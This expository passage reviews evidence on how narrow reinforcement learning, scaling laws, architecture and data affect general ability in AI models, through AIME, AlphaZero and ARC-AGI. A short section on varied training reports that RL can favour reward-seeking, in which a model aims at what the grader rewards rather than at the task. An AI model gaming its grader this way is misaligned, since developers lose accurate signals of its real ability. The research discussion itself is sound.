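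The training method matters as well as the data. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues compared RL on mathematics with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce worked solutions, and found that RL transferred more widely and did less damage to other abilities. Cheng and colleagues, who used problems from the same collection, mostly agree. After fine-tuning on 40,000 solutions written by a larger Qwen model, Gemma did worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics. Qwen did worse on ten of them, even though its AIME 2024 score rose to 63%, almost twice what RL achieved.

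Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, tested five separate skills to explain why RL and fine-tuning transfer differently: calculating, listing every case, simulating a process, recalling facts and checking for errors. Models trained with RL stayed fairly even across the five. Fine-tuned models improved sharply at one or two and often fell below their starting level at others. Neither method helped much with tasks that need no reasoning, so even RL transferred mainly to problems solved in ways similar to mathematics.

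### One attempt or a thousand

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will usually fail a test that allows one attempt, although the solution is within its reach. Researchers therefore distinguish Pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, from Pass@N, the share it solves at least once in N attempts. If *p* is the chance of success in one attempt at a given problem, then

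Pass@N = average over problems of 1 − (1 − *p*)^N

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If RL only elicits skills the model already has, it should raise Pass@1 without raising Pass@N much when N is large.

Yang Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025 and found that base models often solved more problems than RL-trained ones when both had many attempts. Suppose, for example, that a base model solves one problem half the time and another once in 200 attempts. If RL raises the success rate on the first to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero, Pass@1 rises from 25% to 45%, but Pass@1024 falls from almost 100% to 50%. In the same year, however, other researchers found that prolonged RL increased the number of problems a model could solve at all.

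Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in the same model, Qwen, when they compared its results before and after RL on mathematics alone. BoxNet is a task from the Reasoning Gym collection.

| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
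| CodeContests | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

The AIME figures are too uncertain to support either side. Each year's test has 30 questions, and the drop on the 2024 test was from 27 solved to 25. The base model had solved one of the two lost questions only three times in 1,024 attempts, and the other only once. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 64% chance of getting any given question right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Other researchers have found that the comparison can change when they check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

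BoxNet is better evidence that mathematics training can help with quite different problems, because both measures rose clearly for Qwen. Gemma's Pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30%, but its Pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. Qwen's gain doesn't prove that it acquired a new skill, because RL may only have made it more likely to solve problems it could already solve on rare occasions. For example, if RL raises the chance of solving a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from 10% to 64%.

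### Which strategies survive

Cheng and colleagues compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after the mathematics training, with 16 answers per question from each version. They used a language model to sort the answers by strategy. Trying every possibility and simplifying the algebra counted as different strategies, but the same method in different notation did not. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. One programming question asked for the smallest difference between two numbers at least a certain number of positions apart in a list. The base model used three methods, and the trained model used the most efficient of them, binary search, all 16 times.

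Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On a question about finding patterns in text, the base model compared every pair of positions each time, while the trained model used binary search in 11 of its 16 answers. This suggests that training did more than narrow the choice among strategies the base model already used. But a strategy that the base model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 answers, so the true share of answers with new strategies could be far below 12.7%.

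Cheng and colleagues then built a mathematical model of how such changes spread from training problems to others. They assume that a language model first chooses a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. For a new problem, they score each strategy by adding up the training problems on which it works, giving more weight to those that resemble the new one. Let S be the strategies with the highest score and V the strategies that solve the new problem. They prove that, once training has run its course, the chance of choosing a strategy that works is

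P(V after RL) = P(S and V before RL) / P(S before RL)

RL removes every strategy outside S and keeps the base model's relative probabilities for the strategies in S. Suppose the base model uses strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training favours A and B equally. C's probability then falls to zero, while A's rises to 0.625 and B's to 0.375, which keeps their ratio at 5 to 3.

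| Strategies that solve the new task | Chance before RL | Chance after RL |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 |
| B or C | 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 |
| C only | 0.2 | 0 |

The same training makes the model better at the first task, worse at the second and unable to do the third, without teaching it anything new. Base models with different preferences can also move in opposite directions on the same task. If another model used A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, its chance of solving the task that B or C solves would fall only from 0.8 to 0.75. On a task that A or C solves, its chance would fall from 0.4 to 0.25, while the first model's would fall from 0.7 to 0.625.

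The limit is harsher than it looks, because only strategies tied for the highest score survive. If A worked on 100 equally relevant training problems and B on 99 of them, B would eventually vanish as well. Real training stops long before that. Cheng and colleagues show that at any earlier point, each strategy's old probability gets multiplied by

(its probability on the training problem now / its probability there at the start)^c

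for every training problem, where *c* measures how similar that problem is to the new one. The results are then rescaled to add up to one. Suppose training on a single problem has cut C from 0.2 to 0.04 there. On a new problem with the same starting probabilities and *c* = 0.5, C falls from 0.2 to about 0.09. With *c* = 0 it does not change. Transfer from narrow training therefore depends on how similar the model's internal representation makes the two problems, which pretraining largely determines.

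The proof needs strong assumptions, including that the training problems have nothing in common in the model's internal representation. More importantly, it assumes a fixed list of strategies, which rules out new ones from the start. The theorem shows that elicitation could produce every pattern in the tables, including a higher Pass@1024, but not that elicitation was the actual cause.

Results on individual problems suggest that narrow RL can suppress a good method in its own domain while making another problem solvable. In one CodeContests problem, the program must sum the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the list first. After RL on mathematics and programming, all 1,024 attempts failed because the programs were too slow. On a problem about switching on lamps, the same training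 raised the number of successes from zero to 74.

### When researchers control the pretraining

Nobody can list everything that Qwen or Gemma learned before RL, so it is hard to say what counts as new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. Each problem combines several quantities, such as the numbers of animals in different parts of a zoo, and its difficulty is the number of operations it requires. They count an answer as correct only if every step and the result are right, which rules out lucky guesses.

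They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with two to ten operations. They then trained it with RL on 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems as easy as those in pretraining, RL raised Pass@1 but never Pass@128. On harder problems, RL raised Pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model could do reliably. RL on problems with 17 to 20 operations was much less useful.

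The hardest problems gave RL too few successes to reinforce. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will succeed at least once in only about 0.16% of batches of 16 attempts. RL also has little to improve on problems the model already solves nearly every time. Zhang and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed. Yue and colleagues had tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while several studies that found new abilities used artificial tasks that pretraining hardly covers.

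A second experiment is more of a problem for the narrow position. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, and varied how many two-operation problems they included from another. The two settings used the same arithmetic but different wording, for example about animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. They then applied RL equally to both settings. When the second setting made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%, the models failed to transfer their skill to it, even though they practised on it during RL. When it made up 1%, they succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

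One per cent of 10 billion tokens is still about 100 million. The result suggests that broad pretraining makes narrow RL work by giving the model some initial ability in many kinds of problem. Adding a stage between pretraining and RL also helped. When Zhang and colleagues used part of the same computing budget to train the model to predict the text of problems near the limit of its ability, the model did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than with RL alone.

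Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, used an even simpler world, in which a transformer applies rewriting rules to turn one string of symbols into another. They pretrained it on chains of basic rewrites, then rewarded it only for a correct final answer. RL enabled it to solve problems outside the training set, and they could check every step for new procedures. Experiments like these are the best way to separate new ability from elicitation, but they do so by keeping training and test problems within one small family.

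### Practising the parts or the whole

Many abilities that look new after RL may be new combinations of old skills. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, attributes the success of RL on unfamiliar problems to such recombination. If so, developers could seek general ability from narrow training by teaching a model a few basic skills very thoroughly and relying on it to combine them.

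He, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that this works badly. They trained models to update data structures, which programs use to organise information. One group was trained on single operations, such as inserting the number 4 at a certain position in a list. Another was trained on sequences of operations, in which each step starts from the result of the last. Both groups had the same number of training steps. The training problems had lengths of five to ten, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30.

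The models that practised single operations got better at those but barely improved at sequences, while those that practised sequences improved at both. The difference was larger when the sequences mixed insertions with deletions, and largest for a task that required working on separate branches and then merging the results. On that task, the models were nearly perfect at single steps before and after training, but the scores of those that had practised only single steps soon fell to almost zero as the problems grew.

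Accumulating errors partly explain this. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. Sequences also produce intermediate results that a model never encounters when it is trained on each operation separately. Training on the whole task addresses both problems, but developers must know in advance which combinations will matter.

In *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, Zhang and Khattab (2026) argue that transformers still combine familiar skills poorly, so each new domain requires its own training data and developers keep adding environments to the RL stage. They propose a better harness, the software that runs a model and divides its work into separate calls. If every call resembles something from training, the system can handle longer or unfamiliar tasks. Some of the system's generality would then come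 from the harness's design, which is closer to the architecture position than to either breadth or narrowness.

### From games to mathematics

Games are a stronger test of transfer than mathematics because they resemble most other tasks even less. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Bo Liu and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model play three-card Kuhn poker against itself. They reported improvements of 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning, and further improvement when they added noughts and crosses and a negotiation game. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), Yunfei Xie and colleagues used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which handles both images and text, on simple arcade games such as Snake. The model then did better on mathematics problems with pictures, although the games contained no equations or diagrams.

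These are real cases of far transfer, and they suggest that variety helps, since training on several games worked better than training on one. But a poker game with three cards can't teach a model what a triangle is or how to read a question. Poker rewards considering each case and weighing the chances, and a model trained on the web has already seen both habits in many worked solutions. Playing could make the model use them more often.

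The same objection applies to nearly all the evidence that RL in one domain helps in others. The game-playing models and those trained by Cheng and colleagues and by He and colleagues had all learned from broad text first. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Abdulsalam and colleagues are exceptions, but their models improved only on other problems of the same family. No study here shows that narrow RL can improve a narrowly pretrained model's performance in an unrelated domain.

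*Neural Thickets* (2026) gives another reason to credit the pretraining. It describes pretrained weights as densely surrounded by specialists, so that small random changes to the weights can produce a model that is better at a particular task. Its training method tries such changes at random, keeps the resulting models that score well and combines their answers. If random changes are enough to find a specialist, most of what the specialist needs must already be in the pretrained model, and RL needs to change the weights only slightly.

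### Why varied training might favour general strategies

RL can reward a trick that works in one environment or a strategy that works in many. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for predicting which will spread. The framework divides the change in how often a model shows a trait into the training pressures that cause it, and the researchers tested it on several RL set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

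An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives a simple reason. When a model practises a general strategy in one environment, some of the benefit carries over to the others, while practising a local trick helps mainly where the trick works. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trick improves three times as fast as a general strategy in any one environment, and that a tenth of each improvement in the general strategy carries over to every other environment. If a fixed amount of practice is split equally among *N* environments, the trick improves by 3/*N* in each, and the general strategy by (1 + 0.1(*N* − 1))/*N*.

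| Environments | Improvement in local trick | Improvement in general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 21 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 101 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The trick wins easily with one environment, but the general strategy wins with more than 21. The regression experiments had a similar task-diversity threshold, although there the alternative to a general method was memorising the tasks. In the simulations for *Physics of RL*, the general strategy needed more environments to win when it was rarer at the start, and the boundary between the two outcomes was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

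The strategy discussed in both works is reward-seeking, which developers don't want. A model works out what the grader will reward and aims for that. This works in almost any environment with a grader, and a model can use it without becoming more capable at anything else. As a commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out, arithmetic probably generalises well too, so the argument applies equally to useful skills. But it gives no reason to expect that varied training will select only useful skills.

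*Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that answers divide neatly into those that use the general strategy and those that don't, and that getting better at one kind of answer never helps with the other. Even in the paper's theoretical model, when a strategy and the skill of using it carry over equally well, adding environments favours that strategy only if it already earns more reward than the local tricks or if the model being trained learns to use it unusually fast.

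## What scaling results show about data, size and architecture

Developers keep making models larger and training them on more text partly because they can predict how much the extra spending will improve the models. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data or the computation used. These laws are the main quantitative evidence for the scale position, and researchers have also used them to compare architectures.

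### How loss falls with size and data

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses to the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can be certain what a writer will put next. The second term is the cost of the model's limited size, and the third is the cost of training on a limited amount of text.

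In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of these runs from the coloured dots in a published chart and found that the original constants fitted them poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early, as one of them later confirmed.

| Constants | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
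| Corrected | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Hoffmann and colleagues also trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974. The next table gives the loss with half or twice the data.

| Training tokens | Loss, corrected constants | Loss, original constants |
|---|---|---|
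| 0.7 trillion | 1.996 | 1.952 |
| 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 1.921 |
| 2.8 trillion | 1.957 | 1.895 |

Each doubling helps less than the one before. With unlimited data, a model of this size would still have a loss of 1.899, because the size term would remain.

The correction matters more for how developers should divide their computation between model size and data. At Chinchilla's scale, the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had advised developers with ten times the computation to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor. Chinchilla used about as much computation as Gopher, an older model with four times as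 many parameters and about a fifth of the data, and beat it on a wide range of tests.

Many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the 20-token rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula described the original runs well when fitted to all of them. When it was fitted only to smaller runs, its predictions for larger runs became less accurate the further those runs were from the fitted range.

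### Amount is not breadth

D counts tokens, and the formula has no term for how many subjects they cover. A model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of railway timetables would probably have a much lower loss than Chinchilla, because timetables are easier to predict, but it would be useless for almost anything else. The formula's constants therefore apply to one mixture of text, and losses on different mixtures aren't comparable.

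Very narrow data can produce scaling laws too, so a smooth loss curve is no sign that a model is becoming general. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers to predict random walks, which move from point to point around a network by chance, and the loss still followed a scaling law. When they trained on text generated by simpler and simpler language models, the scaling exponents changed steadily.

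### Architectures at different scales

Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's shape had little effect on its loss. With the number of parameters held constant, a model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The difference is small, but by their own formula, a model would need about 50% more parameters to lower its loss by 3%. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) disputes the finding, arguing that depth and width have different scaling exponents and that transformers should be wider rather than deeper. These comparisons are all between transformers, not between different architectures.

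*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures by training over 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The best architecture depended on the scale. The Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, did well on language tests when small but lost its advantage as it grew. The plain transformer improved most reliably with size, though it was often not the best at a particular size. Enlarging a model from the "base" to the "large" size lowered perplexity by 8.4% for the plain transformer, but by only 2.7% for Performer, a variant whose form of attention takes less computation.

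A comparison at one small scale can therefore pick the wrong design, so small tests against transformers are not enough to justify dismissing or promoting a new architecture.

### Where the efficiency gains came from

Developers can now reach a given level of performance with far less computation than before. By one widely cited estimate, language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes were responsible. They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time, and compared transformers with LSTMs, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory.

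Most of the components each reduced the computation needed by less than half. The switch from LSTMs to transformers mattered much more, and its benefit grew with scale. Transformers were about 8 times as efficient as LSTMs at reaching a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the computation used by leading models in 2023 and attribute a 352-fold gain to this switch, out of a total gain of 3,360-fold. Balancing model size and data better, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended, adds a factor of 3.7.

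These figures depend on extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the results are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of computation. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) did measure the effect of data. They combined model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. At their largest compute budget, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Patel and Han's oldest design, GPT-2, was already a transformer. Their budget was also about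 60,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for larger models because those models can store more.

"Better data" here mostly means better selected data, so this is not clear support for the breadth position. The best collection used a classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model's performance. The Pile, a deliberately diverse collection of 22 sources including patents, computer code and parliamentary debates, did much worse than a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Patel and Han think that little of what a model learns from patents or code carries over to multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, though they expect The Pile to do better than the Reddit-linked collection at larger scales because it contains more text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge similarly argues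 that recent gains came largely from data better matched to the tasks developers care about.

### Cheaper or newly possible

Efficiency figures are evidence only that one architecture reaches a given loss with fewer resources than another. People who see architecture as the route to AGI usually make a stronger claim, that the right design could do something that present designs cannot do at any scale.

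Suppose the part of the loss above E falls as C^(−0.10) for one design and C^(−0.05) for another, where C is the computation and the exponents are invented for illustration. To halve that part, the first design needs about 1,000 times as much computation and the second about a million times as much. The second design may be impractical, but it can still reach the same loss in principle. The stronger claim, that it can never match the first, would require its loss to level off above the first's, or a task it kept failing however large it became.

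Some results hint at such limits. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted tokens early in a passage as well as transformers did, but couldn't match them on later tokens, which have more text before them. In Tay and colleagues' experiments, ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every layer, performed worse as it grew, though this may be because their version shared more weights than the original. None of the comparisons here establishes that an architecture lacks an ability at every scale, and none can rule out that a future architecture could do something transformers cannot.

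Gundlach and colleagues warn that if the best designs show their advantage only at great scale, researchers without much computation may never recognise them. Any missing ingredient could therefore take a lot of computation to find, even if it is simple.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton argued that general methods that can use more computation outperform, in the long run, methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion by searching huge numbers of positions, after researchers had spent years trying to program in a grandmaster's understanding. Systems that learned from large amounts of data overtook those that relied on rules about sounds in speech recognition and on hand-designed edge detectors in computer vision. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers had put their own insight into the methods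 that lost.

People often cite the essay in support of scaling up current models, and it supports part of that position by predicting that computation will outperform expert knowledge. But Sutton advises looking for search and learning methods that keep improving with computation, and these could well be new ones. The transformer was itself a new general method, and Sutton is now working on another kind of agent, called OaK. The essay therefore counts against an architecture with built-in facts about physics or grammar, but not against one that learns in a better way.

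The lesson also doesn't favour narrow training. Deep Blue mastered chess with a simple method and enough computation, but it could do nothing else. A learner still needs an inductive bias, and the convolutional networks that overtook hand-designed vision systems have one.

### Whether lower loss means more general ability

Developers want useful abilities, and loss is only a proxy for them. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages and then measured their loss on books, Wikipedia and other text. Loss was slightly higher on these other sources, but it fell in parallel with the loss on web pages as the models grew. This is good evidence that better prediction carries over to related material, though all the test material was written language much like the training data.

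Two models can also have the same loss but quite different abilities. The table compares two of Tay and colleagues' models after fine-tuning. The second replaces attention with convolutions, which combine nearby tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining loss | Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | Questions about a passage (SQuAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 223 million | 1.75 | 74.0 | 86.3 |
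| Lightweight convolution | 2.3 billion | 1.75 | 64.1 | 72.9 |

The convolutional model did much worse despite having ten times as many parameters. Tay and colleagues suggest that many of these tasks require comparing two pieces of text, which convolutions do badly. So architecture affects what a model can do at a given loss, as well as how much compute it needs to reach that loss.

### One common factor or several

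Models that do better on one test tend to do better on others, as they should if scale produces general ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between tests, where 1 would mean that two tests put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for tests in different categories.

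Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago, and look for a common factor behind it, a single quantity that accounts for as much of the variation in scores as possible. If *k* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first factor explains

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

of the variation. For four tests with a correlation of 0.9, that is 92.5%. With no correlation, it would be 25%.

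The first factor usually explains a large share of the variance in language models' scores. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found about 66% across 591 models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 models on ten tests. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%, but kept up to three factors. In people, the first factor typically explains 40–60%, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

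Krakauer also tracked the factor over time on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Its share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began training models specifically for reasoning. Training for particular skills could be making abilities less correlated, but the two groups contained only eight and four models, so the drop may be due to chance.

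In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) had far more data, with scores from over 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. A general factor plus a separate factor for each test described the scores best. The general factor rose very consistently with model size, which is about the best evidence here that scale improves something broad. Raw test scores rose much less consistently, and gains with scale on one test sometimes came with worse performance on another. Many of the models were modified copies of a few originals, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests, although Hardy and colleagues tried to correct for this.

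Researchers disagree about the number of factors partly because they use different models and tests, as the *ADELE technical blog* points out. A group of models from GPT-2 to the present will show a strong common factor almost automatically, because the old models do badly on every kind of test. Adding people also changes the result. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) included human test-takers and found that four kinds of skill predicted scores much better than one. By August 2026, models had outscored every human group on scientific knowledge, while human experts still led on abstract puzzles. This comparison predates GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, and the index had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and test.

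### Skills that developers buy one by one

Benchmark scores can share a common factor even if no single underlying ability produces them. Suppose three companies with small, medium and large budgets each buy separate training data for mathematics, programming and law, and their models score 30, 60 and 90 respectively on every subject. Scores on the three subjects would correlate perfectly, even if training on mathematics hadn't improved programming at all. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this the "contingent" explanation, as opposed to a "deep" one in which a single ability improves performance on everything.

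Epoch AI's analysis found one large factor, which explained about half the variation, and a much weaker second one. Anthropic's Claude models scored high on the second factor: they were good at working through tasks with software but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. This fits the contingent explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on such tasks, though the second factor was only borderline significant. More recent models are also uneven. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics in September 2026 with a score of 170, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

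AI researcher Andrew Ng writes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that the first language models became fairly general by training on the public web. Once developers had used most of it, progress became piecemeal. To improve a model in a narrow area of medicine or finance, they find or generate a lot of data on that area, clean it and train on it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments where it can practise. Ng expects this approach to keep working, with some help from the limited generalisation that models do show.

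If Ng is right, much of today's breadth comes from what Ngo called the task-based approach, applied on an enormous scale. Developers would need varied training because each skill has to be taught, and that variety would not necessarily produce a general learner. But the use of specialised training doesn't show that its effects stay within the speciality, since a company might pay for programming data even if the data also improved legal reasoning. Correlations between finished models can't settle this, so the better evidence comes from experiments that train a model in one domain and test it in another. The experiments described earlier found real but patchy transfer.

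### How much a child hears and a model reads

People seem to learn from far less data than language models, and critics of scaling take this as a sign that something is missing. *AI Learning Efficiency* estimates how many words a child could hear by the age of four, using deliberately high figures:

100 words a minute × 60 minutes × 12 hours × 365 days × 4 years = 105 million words

The true figure is probably ten to a hundred times lower. In Kaplan and colleagues' data, a token was about 0.7 of a word, so Chinchilla was trained on nearly a trillion words, more than 9,000 times this generous estimate.

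Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need less data. Under the corrected scaling law, however, even an infinitely large model would need about 188 billion tokens to match Chinchilla's loss of 1.974, more than a thousand times the child's 149 million. If the formula holds that far, increasing model size alone will not reduce the data requirement to a child's level. But nobody knows what loss a child would achieve, and adults are worse than language models at predicting the next token, so the calculation is better for comparing models with each other than with people.

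In *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), which presents a debate between an imaginary believer and a sceptic, the believer also replies that much of what models read is irrelevant, such as shopping pages, and that people start with knowledge that evolution stored in their genes. *AI Learning Efficiency* answers the second point: the human genome holds only about 700 megabytes, which has to describe the whole body, and genes can't contain English or Japanese. This is a strong objection to the idea that people inherit facts, but it counts little against an inherited way of learning, which might take up little space. A good inherited inductive bias would explain why children learn so quickly, and would support the architecture position.

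Counting words also leaves out most of a child's experience. Children see, touch and move things, and can ask questions when they don't understand. However, a model learns about law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which no four-year-old knows, so some of the difference in data reflects a difference in what they learn.

A better argument from the sceptic in Patel's debate is that people can absorb a new idea from one exposure. A child who learns that the Earth goes round the Sun can immediately think differently about the night sky, while a model must be trained on a fact many times before it can use it reliably. In-context learning partly answers this, but the model can't use the idea once the text leaves its context unless another system stores it.

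*AI Learning Efficiency* concludes that a system so bad at learning is not generally intelligent, and that larger language models will not lead to AGI. The first claim is reasonable if general intelligence means learning new things quickly, but it applies better to pretraining than to what a model can do once trained. The second claim doesn't follow from inefficient learning, since an inefficient method can still succeed where data are plentiful. Inefficiency matters most where data are scarce, as in Ngo's example of the chief executive.

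## Specialised and general systems compared on the same tests

Developers have entered both specialised and general systems in the same games, puzzle tests and mathematics competitions. The specialised systems succeed at hard board games, so at least some hard tasks don't require general ability.

### One algorithm, three separate players

AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and gives two outputs: a probability *p* for each legal move, and an estimate *v* of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, a search program tries out many continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried. The share of the search that each move receives, π, is usually a better guide than the network's first estimate. AlphaZero plays both sides in this way, and once the game has a result *z*, training adjusts the weights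 θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong estimates of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the weights small. Suppose the network gives two moves a probability of 0.5 each, but the search puts 80% of its effort into one and 20% into the other. The second term falls from 0.69 to 0.50 when the network's probabilities match those shares. The next search then starts from better probabilities and finds better moves, which become the next training examples.

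*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that started from random weights and was given only the rules of each game. It trained on about 2.9 billion positions each for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In chess, it overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training, though some 5,000 specialised chips were generating games for it. It then won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. It also won 90 of 100 games of shogi against the champion program Elmo, and 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of its predecessor. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so the network must have learned a great deal about which moves to examine.

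AlphaZero's algorithm worked for chess, shogi and Go with almost the same settings. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a game-playing program can be both general and strong, though "general" here describes the algorithm rather than any player it produced. Each game had its own network, which started from random weights, so nothing learned in chess helped with shogi. A trained chess network can't take in a Go position, because its inputs and outputs fit the chessboard. AlphaZero therefore shows that training with a narrow objective, data and environment can produce superhuman skill, but each network was skilled only at its own game.

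DeepMind later trained a single network, Gato, on 604 tasks. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes how Gato could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, all with the same weights. DeepMind turned all the data into sequences of tokens and trained a transformer to predict the right outputs, so the data were broad but the objective was as narrow as a language model's. However, Gato had trained on each of these tasks, which makes it a compact version of what Ngo called the task-based approach.

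### Measuring how fast a system learns

AlphaZero's training on billions of positions illustrates why François Chollet doesn't treat skill alone as intelligence. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) restates his 2019 definition of a general intelligence as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems it was neither designed nor trained to solve. If one person reaches a certain chess rating after 200 hours of practice and another after 2,000, they are equally skilled, but the first learned ten times as efficiently. Enough practice can make up for inefficient learning, so a test of intelligence has to use problems that nobody can practise for.

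Chollet designed his test, ARC-AGI, to do this with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows two or more pairs of grids, each with up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. In one family of puzzles, for example, the solver has to join scattered horizontal coloured bars into a neat stack. Every puzzle has a different rule, but the rules use only ideas that children normally have by the age of four, such as objects, simple counting, and inside versus outside. People take about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, and about five minutes to solve one in ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles often combine several rules.

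### Small systems built for the puzzles

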